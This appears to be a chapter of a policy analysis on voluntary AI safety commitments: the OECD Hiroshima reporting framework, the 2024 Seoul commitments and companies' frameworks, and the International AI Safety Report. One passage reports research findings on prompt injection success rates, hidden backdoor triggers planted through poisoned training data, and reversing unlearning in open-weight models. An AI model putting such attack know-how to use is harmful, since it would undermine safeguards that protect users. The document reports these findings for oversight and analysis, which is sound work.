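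The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. This was 629 days after the leaders' mandate, a little over half the time the EU needed for the AI Act. At a doubling time of 207 days, the time horizon of the best models would have doubled more than twice between the release of the code and the opening of the framework.

The second stage was slower partly because the OECD had to test the questionnaire on some companies to find out whether they could understand it and would answer it. The first stage needed no such test, since seven governments and the EU could agree on a phrase like "as appropriate" without anyone having to act on it.

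### Thirty-nine questions, and no one to check the answers

The first version of the framework had 39 questions in seven sections:

- how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages risks and information security
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs AI and handles incidents
- how it tells users that content comes from AI
- what it spends on safety research
- what it does for wider human and global interests

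The questions were open-ended and the OECD set no page limit. Each organisation chose whether to write about particular models, the whole company or both.

The OECD publishes the reports in full and, according to its disclaimer, "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Organisations are responsible for the accuracy of their own reports. Participants may use a brand, but it does not certify that they comply with the code. Delegation has risen by one step because an outside body, the OECD, now collects and publishes the reports, but it has no authority to declare any of them false.

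Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025 and found most of the answers general and hard to verify. Many of the questions had the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies often said whether they did without elaborating. On privacy, they tended to reply that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data or model outputs. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results.

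The reports also differ too much in scope to compare easily. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined those with material on specific models, and one focused on models. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists reports of 9 to 60 pages, with a median of 17.5, or less than half a page per question. Microsoft's report was the longest, while Anthropic's was 10 pages, about a quarter of a page per question.

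About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to documents published elsewhere, so a short report does not necessarily mean that a company is secretive. But links make a report a less reliable record, because a company can later change the linked page. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, gave less detail than their resources would have allowed and pointed to their own system cards and policies instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published, but the findings are hardly favourable to the large companies.

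### Nineteen, twenty or twenty-five reports

Sources give different totals for the first round because reports kept arriving. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first publication in April 2025, lists 19 organisations. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, became the twentieth on 28 May. Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September analysis for the OECD, covers 20. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA brought the total to 24 in October and November, and Infosys brought it to 25 on 29 December.

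According to the 2026 web page for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, there are 25 reports in total, and the 2025 paper analysed all of them. That can't be right, because five of the reports appeared after the paper did.

At the launch, 13 companies had publicly committed to taking part. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names them and gives 15 April 2025 as the deadline, so outsiders could check whether they kept the promise. Going by the publication dates in the OECD's register, seven of the 13 had a report online by the deadline. Five more followed within eight days, and some of these may have been submitted on time. Amazon's report appeared on 31 October, 199 days after the deadline. All 13 eventually kept the promise, a far better record than any White House commitment has, though they had promised only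 to fill in a form.

The 24 organisations in the Brookings study included nine from Japan and seven from the United States, but none from the G7 members Britain, France and Italy. Three of the 24 had fewer than ten employees, and one was a preparatory school in South Korea. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework submitted a report.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all reported in April 2025. At the end of November 2026, the register still had no report from Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese developer. Meta had made voluntary promises elsewhere by signing the White House commitments. These absences don't breach the code, but they mean the OECD's findings cover only organizations that chose to report.

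The G7's Friends Group, which supports the process, has 57 countries and one region as members. However, the OECD accepts reports only from organisations in jurisdictions that belong to it or to a related partnership, or that follow its AI recommendation. According to the Brookings study, this rule excludes organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

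### What the OECD found in the first reports

OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the 2025 paper, reports that the 20 organisations assess risk differently. Many combine numerical measures with expert judgment, conduct red-teaming, and use AI tools to test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluations. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that smaller firms concentrated on the risks of their own sector.

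Most organisations either added AI governance to their existing risk management or set up a separate structure for it. Some reported board oversight, and some relied on outside auditors or expert panels. Several published updates about incidents. A committee is easy to describe in such a report, but readers can't tell from its existence whether it has ever stopped a release.

The results on content authentication are less favourable, which makes them easier to believe. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, through disclaimers or product design. Watermarks and cryptographic signatures were still uncommon, and a few large companies accounted for most of their use. This is consistent with the high watermarking average in the White House scoring, because default points had inflated that average.

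When the OECD (2025) announced these results, it said leading AI developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the evidence is self-reported and excludes companies that did not submit a report.

Several participants said the exercise helped internally because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This benefit is plausible, and it doesn't depend on outsiders reading the report. Participants also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, because they thought it would penalize honesty and discourage others. They have a point, since Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House signatories favoured companies that published flattering material. Without any scoring, though, a customer or government has to read hundreds of pages to find out which companies do more.

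### Version 2.0 and a postponed review

Each G7 presidency since 2023 has added something to the process. Italy's presidency produced the monitoring mandate. During Canada's presidency in 2025, a G7 workshop contributed to the Canadian ministry ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, which is based on the Hiroshima principles. During France's presidency, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. The process also continued after the change of government in Washington. The G7 called the code a "living document", but the revisions have changed the questionnaire, and in November 2026 the OECD was still describing the same 11 actions.

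Low participation was a problem in the first year, which produced 25 reports. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French business publication Alliancy, called this a modest result for a G7 project. The OECD (2026) said that the new version of the reporting system would reach beyond large model developers and suit small and medium-sized firms in particular. Participants now answer as model developers, application developers or deployers, and see the questions most relevant to that role. Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, and new ones cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

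Companies already preparing for European rules can reuse some of their work. *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD post based on a mapping of the questionnaire done with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that 80% of the new questions touch on requirements under the EU AI Act or its code of practice. Only 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partially with the EU text.

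The OECD's launch notice (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new version. By 30 November 2026, about 20 of them had a report in the register. Mistral and Amazon had pledged but not yet reported, and Amazon's 2025 report was by then 13 months old. The thirteen companies of 2025 did much better, perhaps because they were mostly large firms with a fixed deadline. The newer pledges came largely from small companies, which the OECD only encouraged to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next review.

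The register had 35 reports under version 2.0 by the same date. Ten came from France, which had none in the first round, while Britain and Italy still had none. Japan had supplied the most reports in the round after its presidency, so participation seems to depend a good deal on which government is doing the persuading. That may be a weakness, as the presidency changes hands every year.

The OECD invites participants to update their reports annually, so the number of returning organisations is a simple test of durability. At least 15 of the 25 first-round organisations, and probably 16 with Google, had filed again by the end of November, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks had both reported in April 2025 but had not filed again by then.

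The full review due after the September cut-off had not appeared by the start of December. On 23 November, the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* began a series of posts on the 31 reports submitted between June and September. It gave 15 January 2027 as the deadline for reports that would inform the full analysis.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, the next post in the series, illustrates what the tick-boxes make possible. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. These statements are still unverified, but readers can count them, which was hard to do with the essays of 2025. Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system around an agent, including its tools, its memory and the data it can reach. One organisation that looked beyond the model, a firm with fewer than ten employees, checks what each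 AI tool "could do without human action".

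## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and their February 2025 deadline

Governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after the Hiroshima code was issued. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and several did. At the summit, four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute this access. The official record of the testing session is an unsigned chair's statement of outcomes. Ten countries and the EU acknowledged the chair's statement the following spring in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

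On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The announcement came 201 days after the Bletchley summit closed, just short of one 207-day doubling of the time horizon. The drafting probably took less time, since Bletchley is only the nearest public starting point.

In the UK government's press release for the day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a world first for so many companies from so many places to agree to the same safety commitments. Nine of the sixteen companies had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and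 xAI.

### Three companies had already written the template

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which grew out of a comparison of these three policies, describes what they shared. Each company named capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Each also promised to test its models for these capabilities, to protect a model's weights and restrict its use as it approached a threshold, and to halt development or deployment if the company's protections were inadequate.

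The core of the Seoul text follows the same sequence, which probably explains how sixteen companies on three continents agreed on it within months. In the press release, OpenAI's head of global affairs presented the commitments as a way to spread practices like OpenAI's own framework. The UK government wrote that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", so three signatories could meet the main obligation with documents they already had.

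The drafters also reused the White House commitments. In a single sentence, the companies affirm all eight in their original order, without most of the detail. So the seven companies that had never dealt with the White House accepted a short version of its list.

### Three outcomes and eight commitments

The full text, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it, has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

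| Outcome | Commitment | What each company promised |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment |
| | II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close its models come to them |
| | III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this |
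| Accountability | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources, and keep reviewing its internal governance |
| Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is implementing commitments I to VI |
| | VIII | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing its risks, its framework and whether it follows the framework |

Commitments II and IV made this text stricter than its predecessors. Under commitment II, a company has to say when severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose that point, and give specific examples. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Under commitment IV, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. Neither the White House text nor the G7 code contained such a pledge to pause.

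But each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, each able to walk a novice through most of the steps to a biological weapon. One company has declared "meaningful help to a novice" intolerable, so it must stop if it has no adequate safeguard. The other has set its limit at attacks that would be impossible without the model. It may carry on without breaking the pledge, because a determined novice could have found the same steps in a library. Under the commitments, companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The day after the companies signed, the UK government announced that countries would work on their own proposals on severe risks, for discussion before the next summit.

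The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". As with the White House text, a company that always came second could argue that none of its models was covered. Commitment VII also has a gap, which Computer Weekly pointed out. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society, and the company itself decides whether either exception applies.

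The companies wrote that they "will" do most of these things, which is firmer than the "should" of the Hiroshima code. But the legal obligation is just as low, because the text calls the commitments voluntary. Delegation is close to zero because nobody was assigned to check compliance. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pause pledge but said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

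### What the deadline added

The sixteen signatories each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, 265 days after the announcement. Because the frameworks had to be public, a company couldn't claim to have kept the promise in private, as it could with a promise to guard its model weights. Anyone with an internet connection can usually check whether a framework exists in a few minutes, which was not true of most of the White House commitments.

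Compliance with the deadline is easy to check because companies only had to publish a framework. A company could comply with a poor framework, or with one it did not intend to follow. The deadline did little to strengthen the other promises, such as assessing risks before deployment, although a published framework would let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its stated plans. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

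### How many frameworks were out on the day

The closest substitute for a count on deadline day is an early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents. This edition dates from after the summit, because it includes the draft that xAI released in February. It also dates from before OpenAI replaced its trial framework, on 15 April according to a copy of METR's page in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The table compares this edition with one from December 2025.

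| Status | February to April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | The same ten, plus Nvidia and xAI |
| Draft | xAI | None |
| Partial document | IBM, Samsung | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

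Unless METR missed a document, at most nine of the original sixteen companies had published a finished framework by the deadline, and xAI had published a draft. The number could be lower because one or two of the frameworks may have appeared in the weeks between the summit and METR's list, though most were probably on time. The copy of METR's page dates Meta's framework to 3 February and Microsoft's to 8 February, which suggests that both companies finished because of the deadline.

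Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies, so the commitments could have led to at most six new finished frameworks by the February 2025 deadline. That is still a lot for a text without legal force. None of the six companies had published such a policy before Seoul, and nothing similar followed the White House commitments, which had no deadline.

The table has 20 companies because Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined after the summit. The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added further organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The newcomers may have agreed earlier, but it would be harsh to judge them by the same date as the original signatories. Magic had a policy by the time of METR's list.

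Nine days after the summit opened, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) published a stricter assessment, which found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of the promise. This is consistent with METR's list because METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project also checked whether it contained what the company had promised, so Meta could have a framework and still fail. No government published a similar scorecard, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites the group's tracker in its account of the deadline.

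### xAI's second deadline

The draft that xAI released in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May to finish it, but Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company also missed that date. xAI released the finished version in August, six months after the Paris summit.

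xAI's August version was weaker than its February draft in several places, according to a comparison by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. In February xAI had committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but in August it wrote that it "may" do so.

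SaferAI also reports that xAI removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Since the document was still a draft, xAI may not have broken any policy in force, but dropping a limit a month after a model has passed it makes the pause pledge meaningless. Model Republic did find a clear risk threshold in the August version, so xAI may have kept limits on how a model behaves while dropping some on what it can do.

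xAI (2025) updated the framework again on 30 December and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. Its record on the Seoul deadline is therefore a promise it kept half a year late, with less in it than the draft had suggested.

### Twelve frameworks, and six companies without one

By December 2025, the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had grown to include frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six companies had published neither a framework nor a summary. They included all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), whose participation had made the agreement look global, and Mistral, the only signatory from France, which hosted the Paris summit. Inflection was also among the six, although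 its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul announcement that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France.

Sources disagree about whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, published a framework. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded in 2025 that Z.ai had published one and was implementing it, but METR and SaferAI both list the company as having published none. The institute based some of its entries on companies' own survey answers, including the one that put xAI in the same top category as Anthropic, with a framework "substantially implemented". Z.ai may have described an internal policy, or a document that METR didn't count as a framework, but a framework that METR and SaferAI couldn't find hardly meets a promise to publish one.

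Not every published framework contains the pause pledge. METR compared the twelve documents and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies' frameworks have all three elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has none. Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) had therefore published a framework, but only six (30%) had published one with the two features that made the Seoul text stricter than the White House commitments.

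The number of frameworks seems to have changed little afterwards, but their contents changed. SaferAI's paper, which mentions events as late as February 2026, lists the same six companies as missing. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* showed Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause unilaterally that year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. But it says the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

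### How good the frameworks are

SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks as they stood in late 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges those decisions and who audits.

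Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon had 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

SaferAI's closest criterion to the Seoul pause pledge was a clear policy of putting development on hold when a company can't achieve the safeguards it requires. Scores on each criterion run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with 50% for a decent one with important gaps. No company got more than 50% on this criterion. OpenAI got 50% for promising to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, but it didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but used weaker language about deployment. Meta promised to stop development if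 mitigations failed, but only when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The eight companies below the top four got 25% or less.

The fourth company to score 50% was xAI, which had written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI's own rules score "may" lower than "will", so it is hard to see why this sentence scored as high as OpenAI's. METR read the same framework and did not count it among those that set conditions for halting development. Differences of a few points between companies' overall scores probably mean little, because the scores depend on many judgements like this.

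SaferAI also calculated that an imaginary company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each of the 65 weighted criteria. On the frequency of testing, for example, Anthropic got 100% for basing it on both fixed intervals and increases in computing power, while seven companies got 10% or less. Any of those seven could get full marks on this criterion by adopting Anthropic's rule.

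This seems to be the study's most useful number because it counters the objection that SaferAI asks for the impossible. Each of those practices had already been put in writing by at least one company. But written promises are easy to make, and a firm that will never train a dangerous model loses nothing by promising to pause one. Companies outside the leading five developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and SaferAI concedes that such companies may find ambitious promises easier because they face less pressure to carry them out.

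Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median real one scored 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could copy them immediately. In risk analysis the imaginary company would score only 39%, because nobody has worked out how to state an acceptable level of risk from an AI model and then measure it. Most companies used thresholds such as "meaningful uplift", meaning extra help to an attacker, without saying how much is meaningful. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds. The Seoul text had said that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but outsiders can't do that when the threshold is worded so vaguely.

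Some frameworks also contain escape clauses. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as is "commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote in the version of its framework published for the Paris summit that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Neither condition appears in the Seoul commitments. Google's clause has some justification, since one cautious company can't do much about a danger that its competitors release anyway, but the sixteen companies had signed together partly to solve that problem.

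SaferAI cautions that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria are an ideal that older industries took decades to approach, so 18% does not mean that companies did 18% of what they had agreed to in Seoul. The scoring method is also weaker than that of Wang and colleagues, who had two people score everything independently. At SaferAI, one researcher made the initial scores for three of the dimensions and another for governance, and two more reviewed them. SaferAI disclosed that it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, so readers may want to discount G42's position somewhat.

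### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

SaferAI read only the frameworks and did not check whether companies followed them. A 2025 dispute over one Google model shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish compliance.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". At first it published no model card, the document in which a developer usually reports safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to breach both the White House and the Seoul commitments. According to TIME, the card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

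On 29 August, PauseAI UK, an activist group, published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI (2025) accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust' over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every release, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests.

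Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that its models underwent rigorous checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, is the British institute that the Bletchley pledge concerned. Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March, the most important fact, which its accurate statement about testing left out.

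Google's defence of the delay was less convincing. In April, its head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental", Google had already run safety tests, and a model card would follow when the model went into full production. Days earlier, Google had given the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users. The Seoul text doesn't define "deploy", which leaves room for Google's argument, but a product that anyone can use is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word.

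Whether Google broke its promises depends on the commitment. The companies promised to report their models' capabilities publicly but set no date, so a card three weeks late doesn't violate the wording, even though most people would expect safety information when they start using a product. On testing before release, Google promised to consider results from outside evaluators and governments only "as appropriate", so giving the British institute late access is not a clear breach either. The critics have the strongest case on commitment VIII. Google had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved in assessing its models' risks, but for months it did not say whether any government had tested the model.

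The framework deadline caused no such argument because it specified a date and named a document. A requirement for a model card on the day of public release would have made the Gemini case just as simple.

Some companies did worse than Google. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. TIME notes that OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay for which the parliamentarians criticised Google. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". The director of PauseAI UK said that the group had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

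The problem recurred in 2026, when Google updated its Deep Think system and told people who asked that its evaluations of an earlier model still applied. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Model Republic infers that people had spent that week using an unannounced frontier model while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Google said that it had run additional evaluations before the launch.

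### Letting outsiders check compliance

Journalists and campaigners can see when a company publishes something, but they can't see whether it ran the tests its framework requires or overruled the staff who ran them. Third-party reviewers could fill this gap by examining a company's internal records and reporting whether it had followed its framework. Naver, for instance, has committed to evaluating its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. A reviewer with access to the test logs could check that in an afternoon, without deciding whether three months is the right interval.

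By late 2025, two companies had committed to something like this. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised a review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore check that the right people had signed the right reports before a release, but not judge whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI provided for outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not of its compliance with the framework as a whole. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did not commit to independent audits of their frameworks.

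A review of this kind depends on how precisely the company's framework is worded. An auditor can't find a breach of "may" or "as appropriate", so a company with a vague policy would pass more easily than one with a precise policy. Unless a government or an industry body chose and paid the reviewer, the company would do so, and it could withhold an unwelcome report. SaferAI gave all twelve companies a score of zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

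## The International AI Safety Report and its interim updates, 2023 to 2026

From the start, the scientists who write the International AI Safety Report have had the independence that AI companies had not promised their outside evaluators. In the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the British government's agreement to the writers' "complete independence" was important to him.

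The report reviews research on general-purpose AI, AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It contains no commitments for companies and no policy recommendations, so its durability depends on new editions and continued government backing. Its findings also have to stay accurate long enough to be useful, which is difficult when the subject changes every few months.

### Five publications in 27 months

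The mandate dates from 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. According to the chair's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023), the countries present agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to produce it. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had proposed the report a week earlier. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), he said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired it and that every country had committed to nominate experts. The chair's statement mentions a single report, though Sunak called it the "inaugural" one.

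Bengio's team has since published an interim report, two full editions and two Key Updates, which are short reports issued between full editions.

| Publication | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | About 200, counted from the mandate |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | About 260 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 259 |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 41 |
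| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 70 |

The interim report took about as long as one doubling of the time horizon, which doubles every 207 days at the rate used here. The first edition came out 454 days after the mandate, or 2.2 doublings, compared with 5.8 doublings for the EU AI Act.

Summits again set the deadlines. The interim report was ready for Seoul, the first edition for Paris and the second for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, and a minister from the host country wrote a foreword each time. The Key Updates were not tied to a summit, which may be one reason the first of them appeared 259 days after the first edition, about as long as the gap between the interim report and the first edition. Readers had nothing new for the first 70% of the year between editions, then received three publications in 111 days.

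Some of the delay was spent on planning. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues list two advisers whom the chair appointed for a "planning phase" from February to July 2025. If most of the writing began after that, the team produced the two updates and the new edition in about seven months.

### Who writes the report and who checks it

Bengio is ultimately responsible for the content. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl have been the lead writers since the first Key Update, and the second edition had a writing team of more than 30. The secretariat consists of staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. Britain also owns the copyright. The interim report credits 75 experts, the first edition 96 and the second more than 100.

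Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that backs the report nominates one member, as do the United Nations, the EU and, since the first edition, the OECD. Panel members give technical feedback but do not endorse policy. Sunak's comparison with the IPCC is only partly right, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas in Bengio's report the writers decide which of the panel's comments to accept. This probably explains much of the report's speed, since 30 governments would need a long time to agree on a sentence about whether AI could escape human control.

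A full edition goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they know about. The panel then reads a consolidated draft, as do a group of senior researchers and representatives of companies and civil society. The acknowledgements in the second edition cover about 30 civil society groups, 18 companies and dozens of informal reviewers.

The Key Updates kept the panel and the senior researchers but seem to have shortened the rest of the process. The first thanks five outside people for comments and the second thanks three, and neither lists companies or civil society groups as reviewers. They may have had more help than this suggests, since the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations as contributors, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy.

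### What the two updates covered

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* that the field moves too fast for one yearly publication, with significant changes "on a timescale of months, sometimes weeks". They focused on new AI capabilities and what these meant for risk.

Their main finding was that recent progress came more from new training methods than from larger models. Developers rewarded models for solving problems correctly and let them work through intermediate steps before answering. As of August 2025, the best models answered about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, compared with under 5% for models released in early 2024.

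The same skills had raised concerns about misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Google DeepMind did the same because it saw early warning signs. In one study, language models were better than 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In a US government competition on cyber defence, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted by the organisers and fixed 61%. AI had little overall effect on jobs or wages.

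The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that developers now layer several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, but that each layer still has weaknesses. Prompt injection, feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, worked about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. Attackers could also plant a hidden trigger in a model with as few as 250 malicious documents in its training data.

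Safeguards were weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models lagged less than a year behind the best closed ones. Developers can try to make such a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others can reverse this by training it on fewer than 100 examples.

The second update also reviewed the voluntary agreements, so the report has become a kind of unofficial monitor of them. Bengio and colleagues drew on the OECD's analysis of 20 Hiroshima reports and noted that few organisations disclosed their full methods or checked whether the controls they described had worked in practice. They considered most of the new governance frameworks too recent to judge because they dated from 2025.

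Two of the interim updates' statements on company promises need qualifying. The first is that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. This is right if the count starts in January, but METR's list already had ten finished frameworks by the spring. Most of the rise therefore came around the February deadline set in Seoul, months before the November update.

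The update also cited a study that found companies were most committed to content provenance, such as watermarking, and least committed to securing model weights. This is evidently the study by Wang and colleagues, which scored companies on the White House commitments using published evidence and gave default points for watermarking. The update's one-sentence summary presented a lack of published evidence as a lack of commitment. A longer outside review might have caught this, although Wang and colleagues had presented the result in much the same way.

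### From o3 to models that recognise a test

The writers finished the first edition on 5 December 2024. In the 55 days before publication, OpenAI announced early test results for its new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note at the front.

Bengio (2025), the report's chair, wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that o3 had done significantly better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, including an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as a sign that "inference scaling", giving a model more computing power to work on each problem, might overcome earlier limitations. He also warned that AI had gained capabilities since his team wrote the risk assessments, so the edition was already behind on capabilities when it came out.

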